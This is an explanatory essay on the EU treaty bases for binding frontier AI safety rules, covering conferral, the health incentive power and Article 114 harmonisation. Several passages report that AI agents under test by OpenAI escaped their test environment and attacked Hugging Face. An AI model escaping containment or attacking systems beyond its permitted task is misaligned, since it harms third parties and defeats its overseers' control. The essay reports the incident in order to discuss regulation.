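# Legal bases for binding frontier AI safety rules shared between states

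## What is a legal basis, and why does a frontier AI safety body need one?

A legal basis is the provision of a treaty, constitution or statute that authorises a public authority to take a measure and sets the procedure for adopting it. Governments that want common safety rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) need a legal basis before those rules can bind anyone. Without one, they can meet, publish guidance and exchange political promises, but no court will enforce the result against a state or an AI company. A coordination body, meaning a board, network, agency or office through which several states act together on one subject, also needs a legal basis, because its staff can do only what its founding text allows. In the European Union, that text is based on one of the two main treaties. Between sovereign states, it is based on an agreement that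 each state has accepted, and in the United States, on a constitution or a statute.

Governments want common rules now partly because, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, and the research firms METR and Redwood Research later published a 91-page analysis of it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both companies are American, but an attack over the internet can easily reach another country, where the first country's safety rules generally do not apply.

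On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders, including the president of the European Commission, jointly called for control of frontier models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they asked for mandatory testing before deployment and systems for sharing reports of serious incidents, and that they asked UN members to explore a new institution. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). President Trump told the UN that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The call is not legally binding, and more signatures would not make it so, so its supporters would need a legal basis for each measure they want.

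### Conferral and the three kinds of EU competence

The European Union is the most developed case of states giving common institutions the power to make law, and its treaties define the limits of that power with unusual precision. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union confines the Union to "the limits of the competences conferred upon it by the Member States". Under this principle of conferral, the states keep every power they have not conferred. Every EU law must therefore rest on a particular treaty article that grants the power to make it, even when all 27 governments agree that the danger it addresses is grave.

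Most of the powers themselves stand in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU, which sorts them into three main kinds:

- Exclusive competence, as in the customs union. Only the EU may legislate, and member states may do so only if the EU empowers them or to implement EU acts.
- Shared competence, as in the internal market. Both levels may legislate, but the states may act only to the extent that the EU has not.
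- Supporting competence, as in the protection and improvement of human health. The EU may support, coordinate or supplement what the states do, and its binding acts may not harmonise their laws, that is, replace or align them with a common EU rule.

Artificial intelligence appears in none of these lists. A frontier AI measure therefore has to be based on a field that is listed, and that field's limits apply to it. A safety requirement framed as a condition for selling models across the internal market would come under shared competence. A measure that addressed much the same concern but was framed as help for national civil protection services would come under supporting competence, and the EU could not use it to override a national law.

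Under Article 2(5) TFEU, EU acts in supporting fields can be legally binding but cannot harmonise national law. The European Commission's plain-language guide to these categories is therefore too strong when it says the EU has no power to pass laws in those fields. The difference matters for a safety body because a binding act could fund a network or set up joint work while leaving every national rule unchanged. Article 168(5) gives the EU this kind of power in health, where it can adopt incentive measures.

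Health also shows that a single subject can fall into more than one category. The treaty lists health as a supporting field, but lists "common safety concerns in public health matters" as a shared one. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *European Health Policy*, member states run their own health systems and the EU mostly complements them, but the EU can set high standards of quality and safety for medicines and medical devices. The EU has also combined health provisions with Article 114, its general power to harmonise laws for the internal market. Whether the EU has power over health therefore depends on the specific measure, and the same will be true of AI safety.

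### What the choice of article decides

The article the legislature chooses as a measure's legal basis determines what the measure may regulate, who votes on it and by what majority, whether it can displace national law, and whether a court can annul it.

A measure's legal basis depends first on its subject matter, and the legislature cannot choose it freely. The Court of Justice of the European Communities held in *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, Re (Opinion 2/00)* (2001) that the choice has "constitutional significance" and must rest on objective factors that courts can review, in particular the measure's aim and content, and not on the institution's conviction alone. If a measure has two aims, the predominant one determines the legal basis. The legislature may cite two articles only if the aims are inseparable and neither is secondary to the other. The European Parliament's *Opinion on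 the legal basis of the Proposal for a Regulation* (2023) adds a further condition from the case law, that the voting procedures under the two articles must be compatible and must not undermine Parliament's rights.

This test is hard to apply. The Cartagena Protocol governs the movement of living modified organisms across borders, and the Commission wanted to treat concluding it largely as trade policy, where EU competence is exclusive. The Court classed the Protocol as an environmental measure with incidental effects on trade. Yet in 2006 the Court required both a trade and an environmental basis for the Rotterdam Convention, which regulates the export and import of hazardous chemicals. Koutrakos (2008), in *Legal Basis and Delimitation of Competence in EU External Relations*, argues that the two rulings are hard to reconcile, since the preambles of both agreements use identical words to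 describe how trade and environment relate. A frontier AI law would very likely pursue both safety and a working market. Its drafters would have to show which aim predominates, or that neither does, and they could not be certain the judges would agree.

A legal basis must also grant a power to act, not just state an objective. In 2023, the European Parliament's legal committee applied this distinction to a proposal for a Social Climate Fund, meant to soften the cost of carbon pricing for households. The Commission had cited Article 194(1)(c) TFEU, on energy efficiency. The committee pointed out that paragraph 1 only lists the goals of energy policy and that the power to adopt measures is in paragraph 2, and it recommended the correction by 18 votes to none. By the same reasoning, a safety body needs a treaty provision that grants the power to adopt measures, even if the treaty lists "safety"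 or "security" among its aims.

The choice of treaty article also determines the voting rule. About 80% of EU legislation passes the Council, where national ministers sit, by qualified majority. This requires the support of 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Council of the European Union, *Qualified majority*). In a smaller number of sensitive fields the treaties require unanimity, which gives each state a veto (Council of the European Union, *Voting system*). A government that hosts a leading frontier AI developer could therefore block a rule under a unanimity article, but under a qualified-majority article it could lose the vote and still have to apply the rule. The choice of article also affects Parliament's power. Article 122 TFEU, for example, lets the Council act without Parliament's vote. In 2025 Parliament sued the Council over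 a measure for the defence industry, arguing that the Council had wrongly used Article 122 instead of the article on industrial policy (Council of the European Union, 2025).

The effect on national law depends on the kind of competence the article gives the EU. Suppose a member state lets developers release frontier models without outside testing. Under a shared competence, the EU could replace that national rule with a common one. Under a supporting competence, it could pay for a testing laboratory and invite the state to use it, but the state could decline.

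Article 263 TFEU, set out in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), also allows a member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission to ask the Court to annul an EU act for lack of competence, among other grounds, normally within two months of publication. A company may sue if the act is addressed to it or concerns it directly and individually. The Court can also review acts of EU agencies that are intended to have legal effects on outsiders. If the challenge succeeds, the Court declares the act void, although Article 264, among the treaty's *Institutional and Financial Provisions*, lets it preserve some of the act's effects.

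Even a modest measure can be annulled for citing the wrong legal basis. In *European Commission v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the Commission and annulled a directive on exchanging information about road-safety traffic offences because it cited the wrong treaty article. The dispute was over whether the directive should have been based on the article on police cooperation or the one on transport. Sharing AI incident reports between governments looks like the mildest thing a safety body could do, but it is broadly the same type of measure.

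### Subsidiarity and proportionality

Even where a treaty article gives the EU a power, Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets two conditions on its use. Under subsidiarity, which applies outside areas of exclusive EU competence, the EU may act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the proposed action's scale or effects. Proportionality applies to all EU action and requires that its content and form go no further than necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives.

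A pending case may clarify the first of these conditions. Members of the French National Assembly have asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the EU's 2024 regulation on asylum and migration management, in the first subsidiarity action that a national parliament has brought under the procedure created by the Lisbon Treaty. The Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) summarises the non-binding advice that Advocate General Ćapeta gave the judges in June 2026. She would dismiss the action. She would also limit the procedure to subsidiarity, so that a parliament could not use it to argue that the EU lacked competence or had acted disproportionately. And she wants EU institutions to explain, in terms specific to each law, why action at EU level is necessary, because she thinks harmonisation is a tool and should not be the goal.

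If the judges follow her, lawmakers could not justify a frontier AI law merely by saying that 27 national testing regimes would differ. They would need to explain what a national regulator cannot do alone. That seems fairly easy for models that reach users in every member state at once. The case is less obvious for a rule about how one company runs experiments in its own data centre, though the Hugging Face attack provides an argument for it.

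### Four steps that proposals run together

Creating an AI safety body is only one of four steps, and often the least legally demanding, but proposals tend to treat it as the most important.

Creating a body gives it a name, staff and a budget. The European Commission set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority in September 2021 to improve the EU's response to health crises. A separate Council regulation provides the framework for monitoring and buying medical supplies in an emergency.

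A rule binds states when their governments must follow it whether or not they still want to. The asylum regulation before the Court does this through a mandatory solidarity mechanism to support member states under migratory pressure.

Binding companies requires a rule that applies to private firms and an authority that can enforce it. The EU's AI Act is the closest example for frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has not signed the voluntary code of practice that helps companies show compliance with the Act, but it must still meet the Act's duties for model providers because the Act is binding.

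The most far-reaching power a body can receive is the power to write new rules itself. A legislature can write a safety test into law, or it can authorise a body to set the test and revise it as models change. Authorising a body suits a fast-moving technology much better, but it delegates some lawmaking power, and EU case law limits how much discretion an agency may receive.

The leaders' call of September 2026 envisages an institution "able to set standards", which could mean either a committee that publishes advice or a regulator whose standards every developer must meet. The committee might need little more than a budget and a decision to create it, while the regulator would need all four of these steps.

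### Three sample tasks

Three tasks serve to test what each legal basis can carry. They are illustrations, and they simplify what governments have actually proposed.

- Incident alerts: governments must share alerts about serious frontier AI incidents with one another.
- Release testing: developers must pass a common test before they release a frontier model.
- Halt orders: a body may order a developer to stop training a model or to stop using it internally.

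A duty to share incident alerts would fall on states, which can share some alerts without a binding rule. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish a hotline for high-risk AI incidents, even as Trump dismissed deeper cooperation. A legal duty matters when a government would rather keep quiet. It may also need a second duty that requires developers to report incidents to their government, because a government cannot pass on an incident that the developer has never reported.

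A release-testing requirement binds companies. The safety body also needs rule-making power if it may add tests itself, such as a new cyberattack test next year, but not if the legislature fixes the contents of the test and the body only applies them. Release testing also leaves a gap, because a duty that begins only at release does not govern how a company conducts its own evaluations, such as the OpenAI evaluation during which agents attacked Hugging Face.

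Halt orders are meant to fill that gap, and they need the strongest legal basis. Companies have already accepted a softer version. In a text announced in Paris on 9 November 2026, developers including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI undertook to plan mechanisms for interrupting their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), though the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Under that text, the developer still decides whether to interrupt its model. A halt order would give that decision to a public body, possibly against the wishes of the company and its home government. If an EU body issued the order, the company could challenge it under Article 263 as its addressee, and lack of competence is the first ground the article lists.

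## What can be built on a power to adopt incentive measures?

An incentive measure is an EU act that supports, funds or coordinates national action in a field where the Treaty forbids the EU to harmonise national laws. Grants are a large part of this, but in health the EU has also used the power to require governments to warn one another about dangerous outbreaks and consult each other before they respond. The first sample task, incident alerts, would require something similar for AI.

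### Article 168(5), phrase by phrase

The health power is in Article 168(5) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. Parliament and the Council use it under the ordinary legislative procedure: they adopt a law jointly, and the Council votes by qualified majority. The paragraph covers three kinds of measure:

- Incentive measures to protect and improve human health, in particular against major cross-border "health scourges". The Treaty does not define "incentive".
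- Measures on monitoring, early warning of and combating serious cross-border threats to health. The word "incentive" does not appear in this phrase, and "combating" goes further than watching or warning.
- Measures whose direct objective is to protect public health regarding tobacco and the abuse of alcohol.

The same limit applies to all three: "excluding any harmonisation of the laws and regulations of the Member States". Binding acts are still possible, as in other supporting fields. Article 168(6) supports this reading because it separately lets the Council adopt recommendations, and that power would add little if paragraph 5 allowed only non-binding measures.

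The neighbouring paragraph 4 does allow harmonisation, but only for organs and blood, veterinary and plant-health measures, and medicines and medical devices. Paragraph 7 requires the EU to respect the member states' responsibility for their own health policy, health services and medical care.

Incentives in the ordinary sense mean money. Di Federico (2025), in *Legal Preparedness and the European Health Union*, puts the 2021–2027 budget of EU4Health, the EU's health funding programme, at €5.3 billion, up from about €449 million for its predecessor. The EU can therefore increase its spending under this power more than tenfold, and with it its influence, without changing any national law.

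The EU has similar powers in other fields. The articles on education (165), culture (167) and employment (149) each let it adopt incentive measures but exclude harmonisation. The article on industry (173) uses slightly different words, "specific measures in support of action taken in the Member States", with the same exclusion. None of these articles mentions AI safety or early warning, so an alert duty in one of these fields would have to rest on the general power to encourage or support national action.

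History suggests that this might be enough. *The European Health Union and the protection of public health* (Seitz, 2023) quotes an older version of the health article, whose first paragraph mentioned research, information and education but not monitoring or early warning. Yet the EU set up a communicable disease surveillance network in 1998. Legislators evidently thought the narrower wording gave them a sufficient legal basis, though their practice has less weight than a court ruling would.

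### The disease-control centre and the 2022 Regulation

The EU established the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control as an independent agency in 2004, under the health article's predecessor. The Centre collects data on infectious diseases, assesses risks and gives expert opinions. Since 2022 it has also assessed how well each member state has prepared for a health crisis, and it can send a task force to help with an outbreak. It can make recommendations to governments but cannot give them orders.

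Most of the duties on governments are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2371* (2022), on serious cross-border threats to health. It cites Article 168(5) as its legal basis and replaced a 2013 decision that had governed the EU's early response to Covid-19. Its last article makes it binding in its entirety and directly applicable, so it applies in every member state without a national law to enact it.

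Article 4 establishes the Health Security Committee, in which each member state has one representative and the Commission chairs without a vote. The committee coordinates national planning and responses and adopts guidance, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds of its members. An outvoted government can attach its reasons to the text. It can also ignore the guidance, because recital 7 describes all guidance, opinions and recommendations under the Regulation as "inherently non-binding". Di Federico nonetheless thinks the committee has changed from a place for occasional consultation to a forum for regular coordination.

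The Early Warning and Response System connects the Commission, the disease-control centre and national health authorities at all times. Governments use it to send alerts, and the Commission to circulate risk assessments.

Article 23 lets the Commission recognise a public health emergency at EU level by implementing act, which is a binding decision it takes under powers granted by an EU law. A committee of national officials first examines the draft, and the Commission cannot adopt it if the committee gives no opinion. In urgent cases the decision can apply immediately. Recognition makes certain tools available, including emergency measures for medicines, joint purchasing and the disease-control centre's task force. None of the available tools requires a government to close schools, restrict travel or vaccinate anyone.

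### What governments must do, and what they may still decide

The Regulation uses the word "shall" throughout, but the duties it places on governments are generally to share information, report and consult. Governments still decide the substance of the response.

| Provision | What governments must do | What they still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6, national plans | Coordinate plans with each other and the Commission; report substantial revisions without delay | What the plan contains |
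| Article 7, reports | Report on their preparedness every three years, on a template that the Commission adopts | How much capacity to build |
| Article 8, assessments | Answer the disease-control centre's recommendations with an action plan within nine months | Whether to follow a recommendation, if they give reasons for refusing |
| Article 13, surveillance | Send comparable data on listed diseases, using EU case definitions where these exist | How to treat and contain the disease |
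| Article 19, alerts | Notify serious threats and promptly share useful information about them | How to respond to the threat |
| Article 21, consultation | Inform, consult and coordinate with other states before starting or ending a public health measure, or inform them promptly afterwards if it was urgent | Which measure to take |
| Article 22, common measures | Nothing: the Commission may only recommend | Whether to follow the recommendation |

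The alert duty in Article 19 is the most useful of these for AI, and its trigger is fairly precise. The threat must be unusual, deadly, fast-growing or too large for national capacity. It must also be one that affects or may affect more than one member state, and that requires or may require a coordinated EU response. The authority that sends the alert must share any relevant information it has, such as the origin of the agent, the place of the outbreak and the measures it intends to take, and update this information as new data arrive. The article sets no deadline in hours.

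These duties have produced at least some of the intended activity. The European Commission adopted the common reporting template in September 2023, according to its *State of Health Preparedness Report 2023* (2023). A later Commission document, quoted by Di Federico, found that all 30 countries of the EU and the wider European Economic Area had national plans and had reported on their capacities in the first round. But the countries assessed themselves, so the results are better evidence that governments file reports than that they are ready.

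The limit on harmonisation can divide a single problem, as bird flu shows. When the virus infects poultry or other kept birds, EU animal-health law prescribes control measures that every member state must take. Article 168(4) lets the EU harmonise certain measures, including veterinary measures to protect public health. If the virus spread between people, governments would have to alert and consult one another under the Regulation, but each would choose its own restrictions.

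The Regulation has two further gaps. First, its reporting duties fall on public authorities, not on companies. Firms that sell medicines must give the European Medicines Agency information about critical products, but that duty comes from a different regulation. *Filling the Competence Gap in the Health Policy of the European Union* (Calliess, 2025) traces that regulation to the harmonising power in Article 168(4). Second, Recital 12 preserves Article 346 TFEU, which lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

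### When a duty to cooperate becomes harmonisation

The Treaty does not define harmonisation, so how demanding such duties may become is open to argument. Calliess takes a narrow view of the power, describing it as a competence for coordination that typically produces non-binding measures. He argues that excluding harmonisation leaves the EU dependent on the states' goodwill and consensus. This is a fair description of the rules on response, but it fits less well with Articles 7, 19 and 21, which apply to governments whether or not they want to cooperate. Di Federico gives these duties more weight and sees more control by EU institutions, and more notification and reporting, in the reforms after Covid-19.

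The hard cases are rules that are procedural in form but affect national law in practice. One example is EU case definitions, the common criteria for deciding what counts as a case of a disease, which the Commission can adopt by implementing act. On a strict reading of the exclusion, these definitions align national rules. They probably do not, because Article 13 requires a state to use the common definition only when it reports to the EU network, so it can keep a different one for its own purposes.

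Reporting raises a similar problem. A health ministry cannot pass on data that its hospitals and laboratories never send it, so the EU duty may push a state to change its domestic reporting law. Defenders of the duty can reply that each state chooses how to obtain the data and that 27 different reporting laws may remain. That reply becomes weaker as the EU specifies more detail. If the EU prescribed which laboratories must report, within how many hours, and what fine they would face for not reporting, it would in effect be writing national law.

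Calliess's own discussion of the Covid vaccination certificate suggests that the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The Commission based its proposal on the treaty article on free movement of persons, but Calliess thinks the health article could have supported an alternative. National databases would have exchanged and verified certificates through a technical platform, while each state decided what benefits a certificate brought. A state that still quarantined certificate holders would have had to notify the others and justify the quarantine. So even on a narrow view of the power, a government can have a duty to explain its decisions.

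A workable test, then, is whether a government can fully comply and still keep the substantive rule it had before. If it can, the duty is probably procedural and allowed. If it has to adopt the EU's rule, the measure harmonises. The Regulation seems to have been drafted with a similar test in mind. National plans had to fit the EU plan only "to the largest possible extent", and states could refuse recommendations if they gave reasons. The Court also made clear in a case on tobacco advertising that the legislature cannot avoid the limit just by citing another treaty article.

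### Should the EU have a stronger power over pandemics?

Calliess's main criticism is that Article 168 of the Treaty makes combating serious cross-border health threats an EU task, but paragraph 5 does not let the EU adopt common binding rules, the most obvious means of doing so.

Calliess's chief example is the purchase of Covid-19 vaccines. A steering committee of all 27 member states oversaw the negotiations, and each government decided which manufacturers to order from and how many doses to buy. But the Commission appeared to be in charge and took much of the blame when doses ran short. Calliess argues that the public held the EU responsible for decisions it had no power to take alone. He also suspects that poorer states pushed for larger orders of the cheaper vaccines. He makes a similar argument about borders. With no binding common strategy for controlling entry from outside the EU,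 governments reimposed controls on one another's citizens in the first weeks of the pandemic.

He therefore proposes adding a point (d) to Article 168(4), covering the early notification, monitoring and control of serious cross-border health threats, especially pandemics. He first published the wording in 2021 and defended it again in 2025. Paragraph 5 already covers most of this subject matter, so the important change is the move to paragraph 4, where the exclusion of harmonisation does not apply. The EU could then set binding minimum rules, for example on testing or quarantine, and member states could keep or adopt stricter ones where necessary.

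The European Parliament narrowly backed a nearly identical text in November 2023. Its version would allow stricter national measures only where they are "imperative", which seems to leave governments a little less room than "necessary", the word Calliess uses.

Either version would need the consent of every member state, because it changes the Treaty. The simplified amendment procedure could not be used, because it cannot extend the EU's powers. Calliess suggests that, if unanimity proved impossible, willing states could use enhanced cooperation, in which a smaller group legislates through the EU institutions, or conclude a separate treaty among themselves. Enhanced cooperation looks doubtful, because Article 20 of the Treaty on European Union confines it to powers the EU already has, so the smaller group would face the same ban on harmonisation. A separate treaty would avoid that problem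 but bind only the states that joined.

The reply to Calliess is that health policy belongs to the states and paragraph 7 reflects a deliberate choice. Seitz explains that the choice was attractive because national health systems differ in their history, organisation and financing. Some rely mainly on taxes and others on social insurance, and the states' laws on controlling infection differ too. Decisions to close schools or ration hospital beds also involve value judgements for which voters can hold a national government to account. On this view, the pandemic exposed poor coordination, and the right remedy was to improve it.

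This reply is convincing for hospitals and health budgets. It is less convincing for detection and warning, where one government's failure to report a threat can harm all the others and little in a national health system depends on secrecy. The argument from national tradition would also be weaker for frontier AI. Member states have spent generations building their health systems, but most have no comparable system of frontier AI oversight for a common rule to disrupt.

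### What the health model offers for frontier AI

Incident alerts fit this template well. An AI version of the Regulation could require each government to name a contact authority, notify the others of incidents that meet defined criteria, and consult them before acting alone to restrict an AI model. It could also have a technical agency assess the risk. None of this would require a state to change its rules for AI developers.

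Article 168(5) supports such duties for threats to health, but no equivalent article supports them for AI incidents in general. An AI agent that breaks into a software company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, does not create a health threat by doing so. The security exception would also matter more for AI incidents, since governments are more likely to keep an AI-driven cyberattack secret than a measles outbreak.

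Some biological misuse of AI, by contrast, already falls under the Regulation. Article 2 covers communicable diseases, biotoxins and other harmful biological agents, as well as threats of unknown origin, with no exception for agents produced deliberately or with a computer's help. If a group used an AI model to design a pathogen and released it, the affected government would have to send an alert once the threat met the criteria in Article 19. The alert would have to include any relevant information the government held, which could well include the model's role. Europol, the EU's police agency, would cooperate in the risk assessment if the threat came from terrorism or certain other serious crimes.

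It is much less clear that the duty applies earlier, when a test shows that a model could help someone make a pathogen but nobody has yet tried. The Regulation defines a threat as a hazard of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin that spreads across borders or carries a significant risk of doing so. A model's dangerous capability does not easily fit that definition. The operative text mentions AI only as a tool for analysing surveillance data and improving the alert system.

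The legislature could probably amend the Regulation to cover such findings. The treaty phrase "serious cross-border threats to health" is broader than the Regulation's current definition, and an early warning has little value if it can come only after the first infections. The amendment's predominant aim would still have to be health protection, because the Court applies that test to every choice of legal basis. An alert system limited to biological and chemical capabilities could plausibly pass. If the legislature added cyberattacks and loss of control over AI agents, health would start to look like a pretext.

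The Regulation offers a model for voluntary cooperation on release testing. Article 15 lets the Commission designate EU reference laboratories, which help national laboratories align their diagnostics and testing methods "on a voluntary basis". The EU can also pay for their work. A similar network for AI could develop shared tests for dangerous biological knowledge and help national institutes run them consistently. It could not require developers to pass those tests before release, or require member states to impose that condition.

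Halt orders are further out of reach, because the Regulation gives the Commission no power to order a company to stop anything. The nearest equivalent is a recommendation under Article 22, which a government may decline. Emergency recognition does suggest a useful design, however. When the Commission recognises a health emergency, it activates measures for medicines set out in another regulation, which has a stronger legal basis. The EU could similarly let a declared AI-related health emergency activate a power to halt a model, but it would first have to create that power in another law, under a treaty article that allows it.

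## When may the EU harmonise national safety laws?

The most likely legal basis for an EU law on frontier AI safety is Article 114 TFEU, the EU's general power to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. A law under Article 114 needs only a qualified majority in the Council and can bind companies as well as states. The article covers measures "which have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". It is not limited to particular industries, and the EU has used it to regulate cigarettes, phone charges and medicines. Paragraph 2 excludes taxation, the free movement of persons and the rights of employees, so a tax on AI developers to fund a safety body would need a different legal basis.

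That definition does not mention safety. The EU can use Article 114 for a frontier AI safety law only if the law also improves how the internal market works, and the Court of Justice has been clarifying how much improvement is required for a quarter of a century. Many of the leading cases are about tobacco, because the EU wanted to reduce smoking but could not harmonise national laws for that purpose under its health article.

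### Four conditions

The Court does not present its case law as a checklist, but its judgments come down to four conditions:

1. National laws differ, or are likely to differ in future.
2. The difference obstructs trade between member states, or it appreciably distorts competition.
3. The EU measure genuinely aims to remove that obstacle or distortion, and actually helps to do so.
4. The measure goes no further than it needs to.

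The first three come from a case about a 1998 directive that banned almost every form of tobacco advertising and sponsorship, including on parasols and ashtrays in cafés. The main exception was advertising at the point of sale, which by Germany's figures made up 2% of the industry's advertising spending. At Germany's request, the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the whole directive in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually called Tobacco Advertising I, because Article 114, then numbered 100a, gives the EU no general power to regulate the market.

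On the first condition, the Court held that neither a mere difference between national laws nor an "abstract risk" of obstacles to trade is enough, because otherwise no court could meaningfully review the choice of legal basis. Future obstacles do count if they are likely and the measure is designed to prevent them. The Court said that the EU could have banned tobacco advertising in the press on this ground. National laws were becoming steadily stricter, so it thought barriers to trade in magazines would probably follow, even though Germany had shown that no member state was stopping foreign magazines that carried cigarette advertisements.

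The ban on posters, parasols and cinema advertisements failed the second condition because it did nothing to help goods or services cross a border. The directive's defenders also argued that differing national laws distorted competition, since advertising agencies in lenient states earned more than agencies in strict ones. The Court called that effect "remote and indirect", in contrast to the titanium dioxide industry, where differing national pollution rules had given factories different production costs. Bans on sports sponsorship in some countries were driving events to others, which could have justified banning certain kinds of sponsorship, but did not justify a ban on nearly all advertising.

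The directive also failed the third condition because it let each state impose stricter rules and contained no clause guaranteeing free movement to products that complied with the EU rules. A publisher could obey the directive and still have its magazine barred from another member state. The Court did not rule on proportionality, the fourth condition, because it had already found the directive invalid.

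### What the Court has accepted since

Parliament and the Council adopted a narrower directive in 2003. It banned tobacco advertising in the press, on radio and online, but not on posters or in cinemas, and guaranteed free movement for products that complied. Germany sued again, this time for partial annulment, according to the Advocate General's opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union. It lost in 2006. The Court found that the directive removed obstacles to cross-border trade and that its restriction of commercial speech was proportionate, according to the case summary in Tobacco Control Laws' *Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament*.

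Germany pointed out that many local newspapers are sold only in their own region. The Court answered that a measure under Article 114 does not need a cross-border link in every situation it covers, since limiting the ban to papers sold across borders would have made its scope uncertain. By the same reasoning, a common AI release test could cover a developer that sells only in its own country.

Three other judgments filled in the rest of the test:

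- *Swedish Match* (C-210/03, 2004) upheld an EU ban on selling snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip. Some states had banned such products and others had not. The Court held that harmonisation may mean requiring every state to allow a product, attaching conditions to its sale, or prohibiting it, temporarily or for good.
- *Vodafone* (C-58/08, 2010) upheld EU caps on what mobile operators charged for calls made while travelling in another member state. The Court accepted that governments under pressure over high prices would probably have acted separately. On proportionality, it took into account that the Commission had studied the alternatives and that the caps would expire.
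- *Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016) upheld a ban on flavoured cigarettes and a requirement that health warnings cover 65% of the front and back of packs. The Court also let the EU harmonise in stages, fixing some features of packaging and leaving states to regulate the others.

*Swedish Match* is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with ordinary language, because it treats a ban on selling a product as an improvement to the market. The reasoning is that differing national bans obstruct trade, while a single ban treats every seller alike. This matters to frontier AI developers because, if some member states prohibited the release of models with a given capability and others did not, the EU could in principle prohibit their release in every member state.

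### When safety is the real motive

Germany's most ambitious argument in the first tobacco case was that the directive's "centre of gravity" lay in public health. The directive was plainly meant to reduce smoking. Under the usual test, which is based on a measure's predominant aim, it would have fallen under the health article, which bans harmonisation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not weigh the market and health aims against each other. It held that the legislature may rely on Article 114 if a measure meets that article's conditions, even though public health is "a decisive factor" in its choices. The Treaty itself requires health protection to form part of the EU's other policies. Article 114(3) also requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes measures on health, safety, the environment or consumers, taking account of new scientific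 findings. Protecting health is therefore part of what a good market rule should do, rather than a competing aim. The drafters of a frontier AI law can likewise say openly that they fear cyberattacks or biological weapons, provided they can also show a real problem in the market.

The same judgment also bars the legislature from using another article to circumvent an express ban on harmonisation. It is unclear how much this limit adds to the four conditions, since the Court treats a measure's effects on health as legitimate if it meets them, and a measure that doesn't meet them is invalid anyway. The Court annulled the 1998 directive for failing the conditions, without a separate finding of circumvention. The limit is probably most useful as an instruction to judges to look closely at a measure when its market justification seems weak and the Treaty bans harmonisation under the more obvious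 article.

Two cases on data show how this works for security. In 2006 the Court annulled the Council's approval of an agreement that gave American border authorities data on airline passengers, because the transfer served public security and so could not rest on the market power. Three years later the Court accepted Article 114's predecessor as the basis for a directive that made phone and internet companies store traffic data, although governments wanted the data to investigate serious crime. That directive regulated what companies had to do, at considerable cost to them, and left police access to national law. (The Court still struck it down in 2014 for violating privacy.) A duty on AI developers to report incidents resembles the data storage directive, while rules on what intelligence services do with the reports would resemble the passenger data agreement.

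The minimum wage judgment of November 2025 (C-19/23) concerned a different article, but it is the Court's most recent major statement on an excluded field. Article 153 TFEU lets the EU set minimum requirements for working conditions but excludes "pay". Denmark asked the Court to annul the entire 2022 directive on adequate minimum wages, and an Advocate General had agreed. The Court upheld most of the directive because it read the exclusion as covering only direct interference in how wages are set. It annulled two passages that did interfere directly. One listed criteria that states with a statutory minimum wage had to use when setting it, and the other stopped automatic indexation from lowering the wage.

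The most important exclusion for frontier AI is in Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. If the Court reasoned as it did about wages, it would uphold a rule requiring tests of commercial models even though the rule affected security, but it would annul an order about how a defence ministry trains its own model. The Court might also annul only the offending passages of a law. It could not do so in 2000 because the advertising ban was so general that partial annulment would have meant rewriting it.

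### Can a state keep stricter rules?

A harmonising law can let states go further, as the 2014 tobacco directive did for parts of the packaging it left unregulated. If the law does not, Article 114 allows only a few exceptions.

| What the state wants to do | Grounds it may use | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a stricter rule it already has (paragraph 4) | Major needs listed in Article 36 TFEU, including public security and human health; the environment; the working environment | Notify the Commission and give reasons |
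| Introduce a new stricter rule (paragraph 5) | Only the environment or the working environment, with new scientific evidence and a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU law | Notify the Commission before adopting the rule |
| Raise a public health problem (paragraph 8) | A specific problem in a field the EU has already harmonised | The Commission must immediately consider proposing a change |
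| Act temporarily (paragraph 10) | Non-economic grounds in Article 36 | Available if the EU law contains a safeguard clause, and subject to EU control |

For the first two, the Commission has six months to approve or reject the national rule. It can take up to six more in a complex case, but only if there is no danger to human health. If it does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved. The Commission checks for arbitrary discrimination, disguised restrictions on trade and obstacles to the internal market. When it approves a stricter rule, paragraph 7 requires it to consider whether the EU law should change for all member states. Under paragraph 9, the Commission or another government can take a state that abuses these powers directly to the Court.

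What a state must prove depends on whether it wants to keep a rule or introduce one. In 2003 the Court held that Denmark could defend its existing limits on certain food additives with its own assessment of the risk, without producing new evidence. Austria asked to introduce a ban on genetically modified crops in the region of Upper Austria. The Commission refused, and the Court upheld the refusal in 2007 because Austria had not shown a problem specific to the region.

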